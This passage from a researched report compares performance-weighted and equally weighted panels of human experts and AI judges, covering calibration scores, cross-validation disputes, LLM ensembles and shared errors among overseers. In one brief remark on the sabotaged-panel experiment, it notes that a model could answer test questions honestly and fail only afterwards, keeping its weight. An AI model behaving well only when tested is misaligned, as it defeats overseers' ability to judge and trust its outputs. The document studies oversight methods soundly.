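|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (the usual score) | Counts in each interval | 27% | 27% |
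| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Largest gap between observed and expected positions | 58% | 49% |
| Cramér–von Mises | All the gaps together | 62% | 48% |
| Anderson–Darling | All the gaps, with more weight on extreme values | 46% | 17% |
| Continuous ranked probability score | Closeness of each answer to the expert's median | 32% | 18% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests pass more experts because they are less sensitive to overconfidence, the experts' most common fault in these studies. The continuous ranked probability score is worse because it rates experts best when every true answer falls near their median. This happens when their ranges are far too wide, so a perfectly accurate expert could score better by pretending to know less. The score also doesn't detect experts who consistently guess too high or too low.

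Rongen and colleagues recommend keeping the chi-square score as the default, mainly because it doesn't depend on an assumed curve. When they used each measure to set weights without an optimised cutoff, the combined forecasts were about equally accurate for most of the measures, but less accurate for the continuous ranked probability score.

### Test questions that share a surprise

The usual score treats the test questions as independent, but they often aren't. The political violence study included questions about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. If violence surged worldwide that year, an expert who failed to foresee it could miss on all eight questions, and the score would count that one surprise as eight separate errors.

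In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated experts whose probabilities were exactly right and checked how often they scored below 0.05. With independent questions, they did so about 5% of the time, as they should. With strongly related questions, they did so 14% of the time with ten questions, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100. Adding more related questions makes the problem worse because the apparent evidence against an expert grows much faster than the real evidence. Well-calibrated experts who knew little about the subject suffered most, since a surprise shared across questions affected more of their answers.

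The simplest correction replaces the number of questions, $N$, with an effective number:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$, the design effect, is 1 for independent questions and larger for related ones. If our two experts' ten questions carried only as much information as five independent ones, the same answers would be weaker evidence that the bold expert's misses were more than bad luck. That expert's accuracy score would rise from 0.0018 to 0.057, just above the usual cutoff, and their weight would rise from 0.5% to 11%.

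In three real studies with related questions, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. A more elaborate version of the correction raised one expert's score from 0.015 to 0.079 and their weight from 14% to 22%. Under other reasonable assumptions about which questions were related, the same expert's score stayed below 0.05. This uncertainty is hard to remove because all the experts face the same set of true answers. When every answer comes out higher than an expert predicted, we can't fully tell from the data whether the expert was biased or the true answers were unusual.

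The correction makes the scores fairer to individual experts, but in Calleo's simulations it did not improve the combined forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. Most of the experts whom the usual score penalised too heavily really were badly calibrated, so the excessive penalties did little harm to the forecasts. An organiser might reasonably leave the scores alone if the only goal is a good forecast, but has more reason to correct them when using them to decide who stays on a panel.

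### Scores for yes-or-no judgments

Overseers of AI systems more often judge whether an output is acceptable than estimate a quantity. If they state probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score is strictly proper on every single question, not just in the long run. If an overseer believes that the probability is $q$ but states $p$, their expected score is

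$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. An overseer who is 70% sure expects a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

Cooke argues that a scoring rule can reward honesty without measuring quality. Someone who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads gets the same Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, though 100 heads would show that the forecasts were wrong. A miscalibrated forecaster can also beat a calibrated one. Suppose two people forecast rain for 1,000 days, each saying 40% on half of them and 60% on the other half. For the first, it rains on exactly 40% of the "40%" days and 60% of the "60%" days, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. For the second, it never rains after "40%" and always rains after "60%", which gives a better score of 0.16. Cooke would trust the first. But anyone who noticed the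 pattern could turn the second person's forecasts into perfect ones, so giving the second a better score is defensible.

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weight judges by how much each adds to the group's score instead of by the judge's own score. They do this because forecasts tend to be similar, so nearly everyone does well on some events and badly on others, and individual scores barely separate the judges. They convert the Brier score of the group's average forecast to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50% forecasts earn 75. A judge's contribution is the group's score with that judge minus its score without them, averaged over the events the judge forecast. Judges with negative contributions get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to their contributions.

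In the proof example, four generalists rate the proof 80% likely to be correct and a specialist rates it 10%, for an average of 66%. If the proof turns out to be flawed, the group scores 56.4 with the specialist and 36.0 without, so the specialist contributes +20.4. Each generalist contributes −4.5. If the proof turns out to be correct, each generalist contributes +2.5 and the specialist −7.6, so a lone dissenter gains much more by being right than they lose by being wrong.

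This can reward a poor judge. If the panel gave these same ratings to many proofs and 70% of the proofs were correct, the specialist's 10% would be far off and the generalists' 80% quite close. Yet the specialist's average contribution would be about twice a generalist's, because the specialist's pessimism offsets the generalists' slight optimism. The specialist would get about 34% of the weight, which would lower the combined forecast to 56%, further from 70% than the plain average of 66%.

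Yes-or-no questions also provide less information about an overseer than questions about quantities. In the classical model, every answer about a quantity tests the same four intervals, so ten questions give ten observations of one pattern. An overseer's probabilities for yes-or-no questions vary, and each probability level needs its own check. An organiser needs about 36 questions on which an overseer said "80% sure" to have an 80% chance of detecting that the overseer is right only 60% of the time, and additional questions for every other level. Cooke's 1991 book proposed a version of the classical model for yes-or-no questions, but Hanea and Nane note that it needs many more test questions and that few studies have used it.

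Comparing overseers by Brier score takes many questions too. Suppose one overseer is right 80% of the time and another 70%, both state their confidence accurately, and their errors are independent. After ten questions, the more accurate one has the better score only about 71% of the time. It takes about 100 questions to raise that to 95%. Of the 1,233 volunteers in Budescu and Chen's first study, only 420 had forecast at least ten events.

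## Has performance weighting beaten equal weighting in tests?

Performance weighting has beaten equal weighting in most published tests, but the gain depends heavily on how researchers run the test and what they score. Most of the evidence concerns human experts and the classical model, and much of it comes from that model's developers. The few tests on AI models show large gains mainly when those AI models differ a lot in quality.

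### Scoring the weights on new questions

An in-sample test scores a weighted forecast on the same questions that were used to set the weights. This favours performance weighting, because the weights reflect luck on those questions as well as skill. Suppose ten overseers guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions. The luckiest will usually get seven or eight right, and an organiser who gave that person all the weight would seem to have found an expert. On ten new questions, the same person would get about five right.

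An out-of-sample test compares performance weighting with equal weighting on questions that were not used to set the weights. Ideally, these would be the questions the organiser cared about, but the answers to those are rarely known in time. Researchers usually split the test questions instead, setting the weights on one part and comparing the two methods on the rest. They repeat this for many splits and average the results, which is called cross-validation.

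Colson and Cooke ran both kinds of test on 33 studies, which had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions each. In the in-sample test, performance weighting had a higher combined score (statistical accuracy times informativeness) than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. Its score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting.

The out-of-sample test used 80% of a study's test questions to set the weights and the other 20% to score both methods. There are 45 ways to split ten questions like this. Performance weighting had the higher average score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good. Its typical advantage fell from 3.4 times in-sample to 1.4 times out-of-sample.

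The result is weaker when fewer questions set the weights:

| Share of test questions used to set the weights | Studies won by performance weighting | Probability of at least that many wins by chance | Typical ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 of 33 | 0.04 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 0.001 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 of 33 | 0.002 | 1.53 |

Colson and Cooke prefer using 80% of the questions to set the weights, because the weights are then fairly stable and close to those from the full set. But this leaves only two questions for scoring in a ten-question study. With two questions, statistical accuracy can take only five values, and any forecast whose 90% ranges contain both answers scores either 0.94 or 0.36, however wide the ranges are. Averaging over 45 splits helps only partly, because all the splits reuse the same ten questions.

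### Narrower ranges at some cost in accuracy

Performance weighting won because it was more informative. Its statistical accuracy score on new questions was about 75% of equal weighting's when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights. But it was about twice as informative, and 0.75 × 2 is 1.5, close to its typical advantage in the combined score. An organiser who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth therefore has less reason to use the weights than one who also needs narrow ranges.

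Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 of them. Its statistical accuracy on new questions averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. A forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would average about 0.5. They consider the loss of accuracy modest, given how much narrower the ranges are with performance weighting. That is a good trade for many purposes, but a worse one for a panel estimating how often an AI system will cause serious harm, where a range that is too narrow could have very serious consequences.

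Results also varied widely between studies. On new questions, performance weighting scored 7.5 times as high as equal weighting in the FCEP study. In the San Diego study, it scored only 0.27 to 0.58 times as high, depending on the share of questions used to set the weights. An in-sample test would not have revealed this problem, because performance weighting won that test by 0.61 to 0.36. San Diego was unusual in that the expert with the best combined score had a statistical accuracy of only 0.03, and the performance-weighted average was less informative than the equal-weighted one.

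Colson and Cooke looked for features that predict when performance weighting will help. The number of experts and the number of test questions made almost no difference. The best predictor was the statistical accuracy of the best expert. When it was above 0.05, performance weighting typically scored 1.54 times as high as equal weighting, and otherwise only 1.14 times. This makes sense, since performance weighting works by giving good experts more influence, which helps little if the panel has none.

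### The dispute over leave-one-out tests

*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) reported an early out-of-sample comparison, using a leave-one-out test. The test removes one question, sets the weights using the others, forecasts the removed question, and repeats this for every question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would still win at least 9 about 21% of the time, so this was little evidence either way.

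Lin and Cheng applied the same kind of test to more studies and got mixed results. In 2008, with 28 studies, performance weighting was significantly better than equal weighting. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) covered 40 studies and found no significant difference, although both methods beat relying on the single best expert. In Colson and Cooke's in-sample comparison, by contrast, the best expert typically scored 1.84 times as high as the equal average, which shows how misleading in-sample scores can be. Colson and Cooke are wary of Lin and Cheng's figures because many of them differ greatly from the scores published earlier for the same studies.

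Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's results and confirmed them, but objected to the method. Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 test questions, split each study's questions in half, and tested the weights from each half on the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Chance would produce at least 20 wins about 0.5% of the time. Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the probability of at least 21. The evidence still favours performance weighting, but less strongly than 20 wins in 26 suggests, because the two halves of a study share the same experts and so the comparisons are not independent. Counted by study, performance weighting won both halves in nine, lost both in two and split the other two.

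Cooke's objection to leave-one-out tests is that they are biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke explain it with a coin:

1. One expert says that the coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. The analyst weights them by how probable their forecasts made the actual results.
2. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts' records are equally good, so each gets half the weight, and the combined forecast is 50% heads.
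3. The analyst removes one of the tails. On the other nine tosses, the first expert's record is four times as good as the second's, so the first gets 80% of the weight. The combined forecast rises to 68% heads.
4. The analyst scores this forecast on the removed toss, which was tails. The forecast gave tails only 32%.

Removing a head has the opposite effect, so every forecast favors the wrong outcome. Over ten tosses, the combined forecast assigns the actual results only about 1% of the probability that a constant 50% forecast would, since (0.32/0.5)¹⁰ is about 0.01.

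The example shows the direction of the bias but not its size in real studies, because the classical model uses different weights. The bias remains when a test removes more than one question. If the analyst removed two tails, the forecast would give each a probability of only 24%. Colson and Cooke's tests may therefore slightly understate how well performance weighting works.

Justin Eggstaff and colleagues ran the most exhaustive test, which Colson and Cooke review. Eggstaff's team took 62 studies and tried every possible split of the test questions, which means 1,022 splits for a study with ten questions. Performance weighting won in 45 of the studies. Some of the 62 were parts of larger studies that the team had divided to save computing time, and some overlapped with Colson and Cooke's 33. Without these, performance weighting won in 31 of 40. It also won in 23 of Colson and Cooke's 33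 studies, scored in the same way over all split sizes. The combined 54 wins in 73 studies would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

### Shuffling the experts

Performance weighting assumes that some experts are consistently better than others. If the best expert on ten test questions was just lucky, the weights are useless on the next ten. Cooke and colleagues tested this assumption on their 49 panels. For each question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among its experts, so that each shuffled "expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times per panel and compared the shuffled experts' scores with the real experts' scores.

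The real panels differed from shuffled ones more than they would have if the differences between experts were only noise. The real experts' average statistical accuracy was above the median for shuffled panels in 42 of the 49 studies, compared with about half expected by chance. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 studies, compared with an expected two or three. The best experts also did better, and the worst did worse, than shuffling could explain. Cooke and colleagues rejected the noise explanation overall, with p-values from about 3 in a million down to less than 1 in 100 billion, but they estimate that it may still be true of about a fifth of the panels.

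The shuffling results are strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues argue that the results also refute the claim that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting. That doesn't follow, because equal votes can match the best possible weights when one expert is only slightly better than the others. Shuffling also can't show whether an expert who does well on test questions will do well on the questions the organiser cares about, which may be harder or of a different kind.

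### The case for equal weights

Bolger and Rowe opened an exchange in the journal *Risk Analysis* by arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to build a measure of expertise that is both reliable and valid. A reliable measure would rank the same experts in much the same order if the organiser repeated the test with new questions. A valid one would measure knowledge of the subject, not just skill at taking such tests. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. In their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe hold that only experimental evidence can show whether unequal weights are useful.

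The later shuffling test counts against the first of their worries, since it found differences that persist from question to question, but it does little to address validity. All the cross-validation results have the same limit, because they show only that performance on some test questions predicts performance on others.

Who ran the tests and how they were scored are also reasons for caution. Cooke invented the classical model and is an author of most of the favourable studies described here. Thomas Mazzuchi, who wrote the shuffling study with Cooke, also worked on Eggstaff's. The main results use the model's own combined score, in which gains in informativeness offset the loss of accuracy. Cooke replies that weights based on a score don't automatically do best on that score, and in one earlier comparison they did not. The studies' data are also public, so critics can try other measures.

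One such measure is the distance between the forecast's median and the true answer. Cooke reported in 2008 that an earlier experiment had found no significant difference between the two methods on this measure. Eggstaff's team later found that performance weighting came closer in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. All the predictions came from the same 62 studies, so this result is weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

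Cooke and colleagues also compared both methods with a simple average of the experts' medians. In one study, they asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The true answer was 200, and the experts' medians averaged 533. But the median of the experts' averaged probability distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, the typical error of a simple average of medians was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted ones. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and using them. The weights reduced the remaining error by only about another 12%, even though they were tested on the same questions used to set them.

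### Results from other groups

Researchers outside Cooke's immediate circle have found smaller or less consistent gains. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues asked 58 experts in eight groups to answer 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. The typical group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 to 0.60 with optimised performance weights. Statistical accuracy was the same for both, and the gain came from narrower ranges. The weights were tested on the same questions used to set them, so the result probably overstates their benefit. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and warn that other cases may show none.

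Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, used data from a four-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. From the third year on, they put the previous year's best forecasters into one group without telling them why. These groups did better than the others, which suggests that past performance carries over to new questions. However, the difference was not statistically significant in the year they report in detail. Adding Cooke's weights within the top group improved results slightly more, but this gain was also not significant, and it was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. Weighting may add little once an organiser has selected good forecasters.

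Hanea and colleagues found clearer signs of a benefit from discussion. Participants made a private estimate, saw and discussed the others' estimates, and made a second private estimate. Most of those who changed their minds moved towards the correct answer. Participants who posted more comments and shared more sources also had better scores, though keen participants may be better forecasters anyway. No control group made a second estimate without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice. An organiser can combine discussion with equal or performance weights.

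A few tests have used outcomes that nobody knew when the weights were set. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, combined human and computer forecasts of US COVID-19 cases and deaths in the first half of 2021. They chose the weights that would have given the smallest errors in earlier months, which is not Cooke's method. Many forecasts were missing, and the results depended on how they filled the gaps. For deaths, performance weights did better than equal weights for the computer models and worse for the human forecasters with one approach, and the reverse with another. The test covered only 12 outcomes, too few to show which weights were better.

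### Groups of language models

AI models can easily answer hundreds of test questions, which removes one of the main obstacles to performance weighting. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tested it on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The models gave a probability for each possible answer. In each subject, Zheng and Zhang used 20% of the questions to set the weights and the other 80% to test them, and averaged the results over five random splits.

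They call their method Cooke weighting, but it is simpler than the classical model. A model's score, $s_i$, is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answers in a subject, and its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This penalises confident mistakes heavily but produces much more even weights than the classical model. Based on their scores on MMLU-Pro as a whole, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get only about 1.7 times as much weight as GPT-5.4.

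Zheng and Zhang first tried a panel of three leading models (the two above and Gemini 3 Flash), then added four others of varying ability. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Panel and question set | Best model alone | Majority vote | Equal average | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, MMLU | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Three models, MMLU-Pro | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
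| Seven models, MMLU | 93.5 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| Seven models, MMLU-Pro | 88.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 87.8 |

With three strong models, the choice of method changed scores little on the easier questions and by up to two points on the harder ones. With seven, performance weights beat the equal average by two points on MMLU and four on MMLU-Pro, but the MMLU-Pro gain was mostly because the weaker models lowered the equal average. The weighted panel of seven did slightly worse there than both the weighted panel of three and the best single model, so an organiser could have done as well by leaving the weaker models out.

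Most of the gain came from giving each model a single overall weight. On MMLU-Pro, this raised the seven-model panel's score from 83.8% to 87.0%, and separate weights for each subject added only 0.8 points more. Subject weights also need more data. They did worse than overall weights with five test questions per subject (85.9% vs. 86.5%) but better with fifty (87.4% vs. 86.8%).

Performance weights did not reduce confident mistakes on the harder questions. The seven-model panel gave wrong answers with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of MMLU-Pro questions under both equal averaging and performance weights. Under a majority vote, where confidence means the share of models that agree, the figure was 5.0%.

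The largest gains came on panels that Zheng and Zhang sabotaged. They combined the three leading models with five artificial ones that were usually reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, the equal average was right 67% of the time, and subject weights raised this to 89%. The weights can therefore protect a panel against members that fail in one subject, as long as the test questions cover it. But a model that answered the test questions honestly and failed only afterwards would keep its weight.

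### Choosing AI judges item by item

The models in that experiment answered exam questions, which is not quite the same as judging another system's work. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested panels on a task closer to oversight. Ten AI models rated summaries and answers written by other AI systems, judging, for example, whether an answer was complete and whether it was "grounded", meaning supported by the documents the system had retrieved. The researchers compared these ratings with scores from human annotators.

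The researchers trained a separate program for each judge and type of rating to predict when that judge would be close to the human score. The programs used features such as the length, readability and topic of the text. For each new item, the system picked the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averaged their ratings, weighted by those predictions, so a judge's weight could change from item to item. The researchers used 60% of the items for training, 20% to choose settings such as the size of the panel, and 20% for the final test, and repeated the procedure ten times.

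The study measured agreement with humans by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the panel ranks the items exactly as the humans do and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On groundedness, the panel that weighted judges by their predicted reliability on each item scored 0.68, compared with 0.58 for an equal average of all ten judges and 0.63 for the best single judge. Fixed weights, set by a regression that fits the judges' ratings to the human scores, reached 0.65, so they achieved most of the gain over equal weights without predicting reliability for each item.

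Fixed weights did much worse on completeness. The table gives the results for the three collections of answers that the researchers used:

| Collection | Item-by-item weights | Equal average | Fixed weights from regression | Fixed weights from each judge's past agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ASQA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| QASPER | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

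Both kinds of fixed performance weights did worse than equal weights in all three collections, though some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. One possible reason is that the researchers set the weights using all the collections together, and a judge who does well overall may do badly on one of them.

Judges' reliability varied a lot with the material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether summaries were grounded and among the worst at judging whether they were complete. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, where it often gave top marks to unsupported claims. The item-by-item system learned to avoid it on long answers. But all the judges did worse on long answers, and so did the panel, since no choice of weights helps much when every judge does poorly.

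The system also depends on human scores for similar material. When Li and colleagues trained it on some subject areas and tested it on others, only some of what it had learned carried over.

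## Why do equal votes often do nearly as well?

Weighting overseers by performance helps less in practice than in theory for two main reasons. Organisers have to estimate competence from a limited number of test questions, so the weights are partly wrong. Overseers also tend to make the same mistakes, and no choice of weights helps on an item that everyone gets wrong. Using more test questions reduces the first problem but not the second.

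### What twenty test questions can show

Take the panel of four generalists with a competence of 0.60 and a specialist with 0.75, and suppose that the organiser doesn't know these figures. Everyone answers 20 test questions. The standard error of the measured gap between the specialist and one generalist, which is roughly how far off it will typically be, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{20}} \approx 0.15$$

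The true gap is also 0.15, so the typical error is as large as the gap itself. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes about 76 questions for the gap to equal two standard errors.

If everyone's errors are independent, each generalist has a 20% chance of scoring at least as well as the specialist on the 20 questions. With four generalists, the specialist gets the top score outright only 56% of the time. An organiser who let the top scorer decide alone, breaking ties at random, would get the right verdict about 69% of the time, compared with 73.4% for equal votes, which need no test. With 76 questions, the top scorer would be right about 74% of the time, which is hardly enough of an improvement over equal votes to justify the test.

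Log-odds weights are less risky because they use everyone's votes, but they are also noisy. A generalist's weight should be 0.41, but its standard error when estimated from 20 questions is about 0.46. A generalist has a 13% chance of getting nine or fewer questions right, which would make the weight negative and reverse their votes. There is a 42% chance that this happens to at least one of the four generalists. An overseer with a competence of 0.90 has a 12% chance of a perfect score, which would give them an infinite weight.

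### Voting rules for unknown competence

Berend and Kontorovich studied what a panel should do when it has only test scores to go on. They point out that no voting rule is then best for every possible set of competences. They compared three ways of turning a score of $k$ correct answers out of $m$ into a weight:

- The plug-in weight puts the measured accuracy, $k/m$, into the log-odds formula.
- The cruder weight is just $k/m - 1/2$. It never exceeds one half, so a lucky score can't take over the panel, but neither can a real expert. An overseer with a competence of 0.99 gets about 5 times the weight of one with 0.60, when the log-odds rule would give 11 times.
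- The Bayesian weight starts from an assumption about how competence varies among overseers. If every level from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the weight is

$$\ln\frac{k+1}{m-k+1}$$

With the Bayesian weight, a perfect score on 20 questions gives a weight of 3.04 instead of infinity.

They simulated panels of five. In the first experiment, they chose the competences least favorable to the cruder weights, and the plug-in weights overtook the cruder ones after about 13 test questions per overseer. In the second, they drew each competence at random between 0 and 1, and the plug-in weights needed about 60 questions per overseer to overtake the cruder ones. The Bayesian weights did best throughout the second experiment, but they relied on a correct assumption about how competence varied.

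Neither experiment resembles a panel of screened overseers. In the second, half of the overseers were worse than a coin toss, so equal votes were right only 50% of the time and almost any sensible weights would have beaten them. The results suggest that even rough weights help when overseers differ enormously. Screened overseers differ less, so the same amount of noise in the weights matters more.

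### Equal weights beat fitted weights in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem decades ago when combining test scores. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared equal weights with weights fitted to past outcomes by regression. One task was to predict how highly professors would rate graduate students from their entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their first university. Dawes first put all scores on a common scale. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

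| Outcome | Cases | Scores combined | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Professors' ratings | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only in the psychiatric study, which had 78 cases for each score. In every study, some set of weights would have beaten equal ones, but regression on the smaller samples didn't produce it. For the professors' ratings, random weights with only their signs fixed did as well on average (0.39) as the fitted ones. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per score to do better than equal weights. If the same ratio holds for overseers, a panel of five would need 75 to 100 test questions.

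Equal weights do well here partly because weights some way from the best produce nearly the same results, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Suppose one rule counts the first of two unrelated scores double and another counts the second double. The two rules' results have a correlation of 0.80, or 0.93 if the scores themselves have a correlation of 0.5. The weights therefore matter less when the overseers are more alike.

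This argument holds only if each score is counted in the right direction. Someone had to know that high grades are a good sign, and whoever runs a panel has to know that each member is better than chance, so equal weighting still depends on choosing the members well.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have written the most about this question. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts, but for decades after that, researchers kept finding that a plain average did as well or better. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015).

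Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blamed errors in estimating the weights. They supported this with simulations and a second look at one of Stock and Watson's own studies. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, then gave the theory. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, giving the first a weight of $w$ produces a combined forecast with an error variance of

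$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

This is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at the best weight, $w^*$. It can be rewritten as

$$V(w) = V_{\min} + (w - w^*)^2 D$$

where $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weighting costs $(0.5 - w^*)^2 D$, because it misses the best weight by a fixed amount. An estimated weight that is right on average but varies with a standard deviation of $s$ costs $s^2 D$. The comparison comes down to whether $s$ is larger than the distance between $w^*$ and one half. If it is, equal weighting wins.

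Suppose two forecasters have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. The best weight for the better forecaster is 0.59 rather than 0.5, so an estimate of that weight must have a standard deviation below 0.09 to beat equal weighting. That takes about 30 test questions. Using the exact weight would reduce the error variance from 0.61 to 0.59, or about 3%.

Estimating weights adds more error on larger panels because there are more weights to estimate. Under a standard approximation from regression, estimating the best weights for $k$ forecasters from $n$ test questions raises the error variance above its minimum by a fraction of about $(k-1)/n$. With five forecasters and 20 questions, the increase is about 20%, so equal weights do better unless their own error variance is more than about 20% above the minimum.

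The formulas assume that errors in the weights are unrelated to the forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, the combined forecast can be biased even if each forecast is unbiased. They also ran a simulation with 30 past observations, repeated a million times. When the two forecasts were about equally good, the estimated best weights gave an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did. When one forecast was much better than the other, the estimated weights lowered the variance by up to about 15%. Since the possible gain was larger than the possible loss, the puzzle should probably not deter an organiser who has good reason to expect a wide gap.

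Weights have to be estimated, and errors in the estimates can outweigh the gain from using them. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes work by Elliott that puts bounds on the gain from the best weights and finds that it is often too small to make up for these errors. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* adds that conditions change, so weights that were right for the past can be wrong for the future even when they were estimated from plenty of data.

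Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They show that the usual tests for comparing weighting schemes can have low power and so often miss real differences. Finding no significant advantage for fitted weights therefore doesn't show that equal weights are just as good. They recommend more efficient ways of estimating the combination, where these are feasible. Low power could account for studies that find no difference, but not for cases like Dawes's professors, where fitted weights did clearly worse.

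*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) again reports that Bates and Granger's weights perform poorly on real data. But in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), a simpler rule that weights each forecaster by the inverse of their recent error had a lower average error than equal weighting and cut the worst loss from 9.7% to 2.8%. The rule's weights were close to equal almost everywhere, except where one forecaster was clearly better, as in the data for Hungary and Germany.

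### Shared errors and the effective number of votes

Long tests nearly remove estimation error for AI judges, but not the other problem, which is that judges often fail on the same items.

The effective number of votes measures how much of a panel's evidence is lost this way. It is the number of independent overseers who would provide as much information as the actual panel. To derive it, we score each overseer's judgment of an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is correct. We assume each score has variance $v$ and the average correlation between two overseers' errors is $\bar\rho$.

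1. Add up the results of $k$ overseers. The variance of the total is $kv$ from the individual overseers plus $k(k-1)\bar\rho v$ from the pairs.
2. Divide by $k^2$ to get the variance of the average result, which is $v\,[1+(k-1)\bar\rho]/k$.
3. For $n$ independent overseers, the variance of the average would be $v/n$.
4. Set the two equal and solve for $n$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

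The effective number of independent votes on a panel of $k$ overseers falls from $k$ when their errors are uncorrelated to one when they are perfectly correlated. As the panel grows, this number approaches but never exceeds $1/\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the overseers' errors. If that average is 0.25, even a hundred overseers are equivalent to fewer than four independent votes.

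Shared errors can also make the log-odds rule fail in the same way as equal votes. Suppose the four generalists all learned from the same textbook and always vote alike. They are in effect one voter with a competence of 0.60. With equal votes, they outvote the specialist four to one. They also win under log-odds weights, because their four weights of about 0.41 add up to 1.62 and the specialist's weight is 1.10. Both rules are therefore right 60% of the time, while the specialist alone is right 75%.

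The correlation doesn't have to be anywhere near perfect for this to matter. If the specialist's errors are independent of the generalists', a correlation of about 0.17 among the generalists is enough to make the specialist the better bet against all four. (This uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for votes with shared errors.)

### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

Kohli measured the loss for the nine AI models whose accuracy on sentence pairs served as an example of competence at the start. On the first collection of pairs, MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

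$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18 \text{ votes}$$

Five of the judges would have been worth 1.96 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.56. All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

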